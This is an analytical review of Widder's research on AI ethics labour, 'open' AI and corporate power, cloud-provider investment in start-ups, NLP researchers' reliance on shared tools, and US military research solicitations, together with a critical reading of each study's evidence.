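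The game did help people speak more openly. One man told his colleagues for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator, even though they built physical systems together and often discussed safety. But players felt free to speak because nothing depended on what they said. A participant who had seen similar training exercises said that people became defensive once discussion turned to their own projects, because they worried about how those projects would look.

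Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly. Their conclusion is more credible because Nikolas Martelaro, one of the researchers, helped design the game. They were more hopeful about the games' effect on relationships, since one player said she had learned "who my allies are in this fight". They did not follow the teams afterwards to see whether those allies acted together, and they relied on participants' memories of ordinary meetings.

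### Whose evidence counts

In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argued that when people complain, AI companies believe numbers more readily than personal experience. Epistemic power here means the power to decide what counts as knowledge. The paper draws on 75 interviews from 2021 to 2023 with researchers, developers, open source contributors and activists. Widder wrote it at Cornell Tech, starting from a question Nafus had asked at his dissertation defence.

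Widder discloses that he had organised against pervasive surveillance and carceral technology, and says that trying to reconcile the language of those activists with that of computer science motivated the paper. The acknowledgements name several Pittsburgh campaign groups and express the hope that Carnegie Mellon will never again deploy predictive policing. He also varied his questions between interviews, and acknowledges that another researcher could easily have drawn different themes from the same conversations.

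The 75 interviews are not all new either. Widder notes that he collected some of the data with Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, and a virtual reality developer who is central to the paper had already appeared in *It's about power*. A remark that men "take up space in particular ways" in ethics discussions also appears in *Power and Play*. Agreement between the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate samples.

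When he asked participants which parts of their work felt like a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, which included ethics questionnaires and often model cards. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release process for one product, and her colleagues left that work to her from then on.

Another engineer disliked model cards because filling them in was "subjective" and a colleague might give different answers. His team was building tools to generate the answers automatically. Widder thinks this misses the point because people need to be able to disagree about ethics. But the engineer was partly right, since test results that depend on who fills in the card are of little use to the next company in the supply chain. Automation is more worrying for a question such as what a model should be used for, because a calculated answer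 would hide someone's choice.

One virtual reality developer was the only woman of colour on her team. She asked for a choice of skin colours for the hands that users see, and for a way to use the system with one hand. She cited research suggesting that diversity brings users back, and she described seeing white hands where her own should have been. She was told that nobody had asked for it, and the team made the hands grey.

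Widder presents this as a case where personal experience didn't count, but the research she cited didn't persuade anyone either. A request from a paying customer probably would have, so the case fits the argument about company incentives in *It's about power* at least as well. Whether the white hands counted as a fault or just a missing optional feature depended on who had the authority to decide. Widder took up that question for software generally in *What is a "bug"?*, a 2024 essay he was writing with Claire Le Goues at about the same time.

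Olson and colleagues' survey seems to suggest the opposite, since women were more likely than men to feel that their employers valued their opinions on ethics. However, the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. The comparison therefore can't separate gender from race and country, or show how a company treats the only woman of colour on a team.

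Widder grants that model cards have become a shared reference point and have helped technology companies take ethics seriously, and he doesn't want to abolish them. He notes that their inventors offered them as one technique among many, partly so that people in different institutions could ask questions about a model. He is also positive about the measurements in Gender Shades, which reached the US Congress.

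Widder objects that model cards make ethics respectable by making it look like engineering, and so push lived experience aside "in equal and opposite measure". This claim is stronger than the interviews support. They include examples of companies trusting numbers and of companies dismissing experience, but they don't show that trusting numbers leads companies to dismiss experience. The same companies might have ignored both without model cards.

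Widder proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who use technical or quantitative methods make clear what kinds of knowledge those methods leave out. This goes further than a paper's usual list of limitations, which mostly covers technical flaws. For instance, someone reporting the error rates of a police camera system might also direct the audience to accounts by people whom officers had stopped because of it. He also favours audits led by activists and affected people over those that companies run in private.

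Humble technical practices would take little effort, but Widder has not tested whether they change anyone's mind, and a better-informed audience may still have no say over the product. He recognises that the power to decide what counts as knowledge often comes from economic and political power, and asks the people who hold such power to give some of it up first.

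## Market and funding evidence on "open" AI and military research

Widder's interviews had shown that the people who build AI often lack the power to change it. They revealed much less about who has that power, since engineers rarely know why an executive made a model public or why a military agency paid for a line of research. From 2023 he relied increasingly on documents that give evidence of company and government decisions, such as licences, earnings calls, investment records and calls for research proposals. He told the UT Austin School of Information that this part of his work examines "corporate power and major funders in AI". Academics call this approach political economy, the study of how ownership, money and power shape what people produce and who benefits.

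Widder saw this as an extension of the supply chain research. In a June 2024 talk, summarised in AlgoSoc's *AI Supply Chains* (2024), he described military funding and academic researchers' incentives as further parts of the same supply chain.

The shift began before he moved to Cornell Tech. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) asked what companies mean when they call AI open and who gains from it. The paper's title page, dated 16 August 2023, still lists Widder at Carnegie Mellon. Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app. Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that Whittaker co-founded. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2024 under the title "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters".

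The three wrote the paper because companies including Google and Microsoft's GitHub were lobbying to exempt open source AI from the European Union's AI Act. This was odd, since open AI was supposed to threaten companies like these.

### What stays scarce when a model is public

"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning for ordinary software, but "open" AI had no agreed definition in 2023. Widder and colleagues therefore put "open" in quotation marks and applied it to any system that someone had described that way, even when they thought the description was misleading. In their account, openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system, but releases vary widely in how far they allow each of these.

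Meta let people download the weights of its Llama 2 model, the numbers the model learned in training. But Meta wrote its own licence, which the Open Source Initiative did not recognise, and disclosed little about the training data. The non-profit EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under a standard open source licence, along with its weights, details of its training and a public dataset called the Pile.

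Even a release like GPT-Neo's leaves outsiders without most of what they would need to make such a model themselves, most obviously computing power. Training takes a great deal of it, and running the model for many users can take more. Widder and colleagues cite outside estimates that running ChatGPT used more computing each week than training GPT-4 had, and that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to add ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. Both are guesses from 2023, since companies kept the real figures secret. Stanford's Alpaca is a better documented example. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, but its developers still took down their public chatbot, partly because of the cost.

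Data is easier to get, but somebody has to select and clean it before it is usable. Anyone can download the Pile or Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The team behind the open model BLOOM combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Companies also pay people to label data and rate a model's answers, and publish very little about this labour. Widder and colleagues point out that hardly anyone criticises this secrecy as a lack of openness.

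The programming tools are mostly open source, but large companies steer them. Meta created PyTorch, the most popular framework for AI research. In 2023, three of its four lead contributors worked at Meta, and the fourth had worked there before. Google designed its rival framework, TensorFlow, to work well with the chips in its own data centres. Most training also relied on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which supports only Nvidia's chips. A model also has to reach people. Microsoft could offer one through Bing, while a group of volunteers would have to find an audience and pay for the servers.

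### How companies gain from other people's work

Widder and colleagues argue that companies have used open source software against competitors for decades. In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in the Linux operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android as open source in 2007, and outside developers wrote the apps that made it attractive to phone buyers. The European Commission later fined Google $4.3 billion for restricting competition in the mobile market, so open source code doesn't prevent a company from dominating a market.

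Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been "very valuable for us" because outsiders' work was easier to fit into Meta's products. When Meta's first Llama model leaked that year, developers around the world began adapting it. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that this had given Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

The paper's MongoDB example is weaker. In 2019, Amazon began selling a database service that imitated MongoDB, a popular open source database. The paper describes the service first as Amazon's own implementation and elsewhere as a fork of MongoDB's code. The difference matters because a company that writes new code to do the same job takes an idea and perhaps some customers, but not the volunteers' code. The paper's overall argument relies on company statements, press reports and earlier research. It shows convincingly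 that companies can profit from openness, but it doesn't measure how much they or everyone else gain.

### Policy, and Open Future's reply

Widder and colleagues took no position on whether openness in AI is good overall. They agreed that it lets outsiders check some systems, and lets people with enough computing power adapt them. But they doubted that anyone would check without money and an incentive. Their example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that could expose passwords. About two-thirds of websites used OpenSSL, and anyone could read its code, but the project ran on $2,000 a year in donations and nobody caught the flaw in time. AI is even harder to check, since people can't predict from the code how a model will behave.

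They therefore rejected a broad open source exemption from the AI Act, which would have excused developers from the documentation and risk assessment that openness is supposed to provide. They also cited the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that an exemption could shift the compliance burden from the large company that trained a model to the small one that adapted it. They also wanted alternatives to corporate computing infrastructure and a wider range of approaches to AI. The *Nature* version also calls for antitrust enforcement and data privacy protections.

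Their treatment of misuse is less convincing. They asked why a public model is more dangerous than a similar one that customers rent from Microsoft or Google. One answer is that a cloud company can watch for abuse and cut a customer off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who use open models, calls this the lack of an "undo button". Widder's own deepfake research had found a similar problem, since users could delete safeguards from public code.

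The think tank Open Future invited the three authors to discuss the paper, then replied in its *AI and the Commons* (2024). The think tank agreed that companies "open-wash", or exaggerate how open their products are, and gave Llama 2 as an example. But it thought openness was worth keeping because it can challenge concentrated power as well as help it. It proposed that the EU pay for public computing power and shared datasets.

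The two sides hold similar views, since Widder and colleagues also wanted alternatives to corporate infrastructure. They mention BLOOM as a partial precedent. Its developers trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer built for the French government, but it then ran on Amazon's cloud. A public programme that pays only for training would therefore still leave developers dependent on corporate infrastructure to run their models.

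### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

*Open (For Business)* described a market in which a few American companies made the models and everyone else adapted them. It called the adapted versions "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was more optimistic, saying that open source licences counter market concentration because developers can study and change a model, and sell products based on it, without asking permission. The market has since changed enough to test both views.

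The best open-weight models now come from China. In November 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the state newspaper People's Daily called the world's largest open model in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The following month Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reported that leading open models were two to five months behind the best closed ones on some benchmarks. According to the Chinese-language news article *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (small chunks of text) compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

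Chinese models are also widely used, though nobody has a good measure of the whole market. They accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that they processed 86.74 trillion tokens in one October week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, compared with 18.97 trillion for American models. But the same article puts the week's total at 172 trillion, so over a third of the tokens are in neither figure. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and an automated system can download the same model from Hugging Face many times.

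DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked first on OpenRouter that week. DeepSeek has also adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is an exception to the dependence on Nvidia that Widder and colleagues described, at least for running models, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

These developments weaken the claim that open models pose no significant challenge to the largest American companies. A developer who finds Anthropic or OpenAI too expensive can switch to an open model that is nearly as good, and can often choose who hosts it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) had already cited evidence of this competition from one marketplace, where the balance between open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and abilities.

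The evidence supports the argument about resources much better. Alibaba, which makes the popular Qwen models, is a giant company that sells cloud computing, and the Chinese developers compete because they have engineers, money and chips, none of which came from publishing weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy, while access to computing remains a barrier. People's Daily acknowledges that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights, so a user may still know very little about the training data.

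Alibaba also seems to benefit from outsiders, as Meta did. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen by Hugging Face's count, or more than 300,000 by the Qwen team's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). So there is more competition than the authors expected, but developers who adapt these models still have no say in how Alibaba trains the next one.

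### Cloud companies as investors

Widder next looked at the companies that rent out computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about two-thirds of the cloud market and invest in the start-ups that become their customers. With Nathan Kim, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, he analysed these deals in Crunchbase, a database of investments. *'Big Cloud' is Building Power via Pervasive Investments* (Kim and Widder, 2025) argues that regulators watch the largest deals, such as Microsoft's $14 billion investment in OpenAI, and miss the combined effect of thousands of small ones.

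Many of the small deals go through accelerators, programmes that give groups of young companies money, advice, office space and often credits for the investor's cloud. Kim and Widder report these figures:

| Company | Investments outside the US | Share of all its investments made through accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,645 | 52.9% |
| Microsoft | 1,001 | 59.7% |
| Amazon | 322 | 25.6% |

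The three companies were the sole investor in 53% to 57% of their deals, compared with an average of 34% for Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. Some Google support programmes require start-ups to use its cloud and take an "AI-first" approach, and Amazon offers AI start-ups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers other start-ups. Kim and Widder want governments to make the three companies separate their cloud businesses from the businesses that run on them, so that the cloud businesses no longer compete with their own customers.

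The three companies took part in funding rounds worth $250 billion, but that total includes other investors' money. Kim and Widder write that the three made over a hundred times more deals than the other four. If they mean the groups' totals, this conflicts with their own figures. The three made 2,968 investments abroad, just over half of their total, so they made fewer than 6,000 altogether. The other four made 80 abroad alone, so the three made at most about 74 times as many, which is still a very large difference.

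It is also unclear how much control a typical deal gives Google. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) attributes 57.8% of Google's investments from 2015 to 2024 to Google for Startups, and notes that many firms in its programmes give up no shares and receive support in kind. A company that runs its own accelerator is often the only investor on record, so the high share of sole-investor deals is partly a result of the high share of accelerator deals.

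Credits can still create dependence without an exchange of shares, because moving a product to another cloud takes work and the old provider may charge for transferring the data. According to CSET's *Funding the AI Cloud*, Amazon offers start-ups $1 billion in credits a year if they build on its cloud. The sums are bigger for large AI companies. ProMarket reported that Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. Kim and Widder's figures don't include how many of the small start-ups stayed after their credits ran out. A study that followed them for a few years would be a much better test of lock-in.

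### Language researchers and their tools

Universities depend on some of the same companies. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch, Widder and two colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, so they also overlapped with Widder's last months at Carnegie Mellon.

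Researchers used to write much of their own software, but now almost everyone starts with PyTorch, Hugging Face's tools and a few pretrained models. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model Google had released. Gururaja and colleagues call this a "software lottery", in which an idea does well partly because the popular tools make it easy to try. One interviewee said "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". This supports the claim in *Open (For Business)* that whoever runs a framework influences the research done with it, though Widder worked on both papers.

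But interviewees also liked the shared tools. New students could start useful work within a few weeks instead of six months, and researchers could check each other's results more easily. However, they also inherited design decisions and bugs they didn't know about. Several worried that academics could no longer afford to build large systems, and one feared "an upper class of AI".

Government money had changed the field earlier. Older researchers remembered when DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave out "patient money" without requiring results. One said that under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the agency wanted scores on standard tests every year. Others credited different officials with the change, and a history the paper cites dates it to the mid-1980s. Some interviewees missed the freedom to try strange ideas, while others thought the tests had exposed methods that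 were elegant but didn't work.

All 26 had published at least three papers, and most worked at North American institutions. Nobody in the sample had given up on the field early, so the study probably misses the people these changes hurt most.

### What military calls for research ask for

Widder returned to military funding with Sireesh Gururaja, who had led the language study, and Lucy Suchman, whose idea of located accountability had shaped his work with Nafus. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), they studied solicitations, the public documents in which an agency invites researchers to propose projects. They began with 46,175 solicitations from a US government website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then removed everything but PDF files, leaving 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

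They read only some of these closely. To help choose which, they built a search engine for the collection, grouped calls that recurred from year to year, and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text by which words tend to appear together. They followed three long-running programmes that the department classifies as basic research, and separately examined DARPA calls from a search for "AI" that returned 101 results. They quote about 35 documents in the paper and say they wanted to identify themes, not measure how common each one was.

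Basic research is supposedly done to gain knowledge, with no particular use in mind, and some academics accept military money only on those terms. Widder and colleagues found that military funding calls for basic research often tie it to military needs. A 2024 fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas "without specific applications" but required applicants to link them to long-term national security needs. An Army call aimed at historically Black colleges was for research on laser sensing, with artillery targeting as a suggested use. Another basic research call concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

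Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because the military draws researchers towards its problems, while researchers' current enthusiasms shape what the military asks for. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, is one example. In 2018 one funding call described its "crippling fragility", and several banned it from proposals. By about 2020, officials were writing as if military AI were inevitable, even while listing many of the same faults. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" pattern, in which an official praises a technology, mentions a defect and offers money to fix it.

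The fellowship's neuroscience topic changed in a similar way. In 2016 it included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. Later versions covered interfaces that would connect soldiers to AI systems.

The authors do not pretend to be neutral. In the acknowledgements, they sarcastically thank Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military", which largely inspired the paper. Gururaja discloses that military money partly funded his other work, but not this project.

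A bigger limitation is that a solicitation records what an agency hopes to buy, not who won the money, what they did with it or whether any of the work ended up in a weapon. Officials may mention the battlefield mainly to justify a budget, and a researcher may add a paragraph about national security to a project that would have been the same anyway. The paper also argues that the "basic" label gives researchers "moral wiggle room", but it includes no interviews with grant holders, so it can't show how many think that way. It suggests that studying the contracts awarded would deepen the work, and such a study would at least show what research the military actually paid for.
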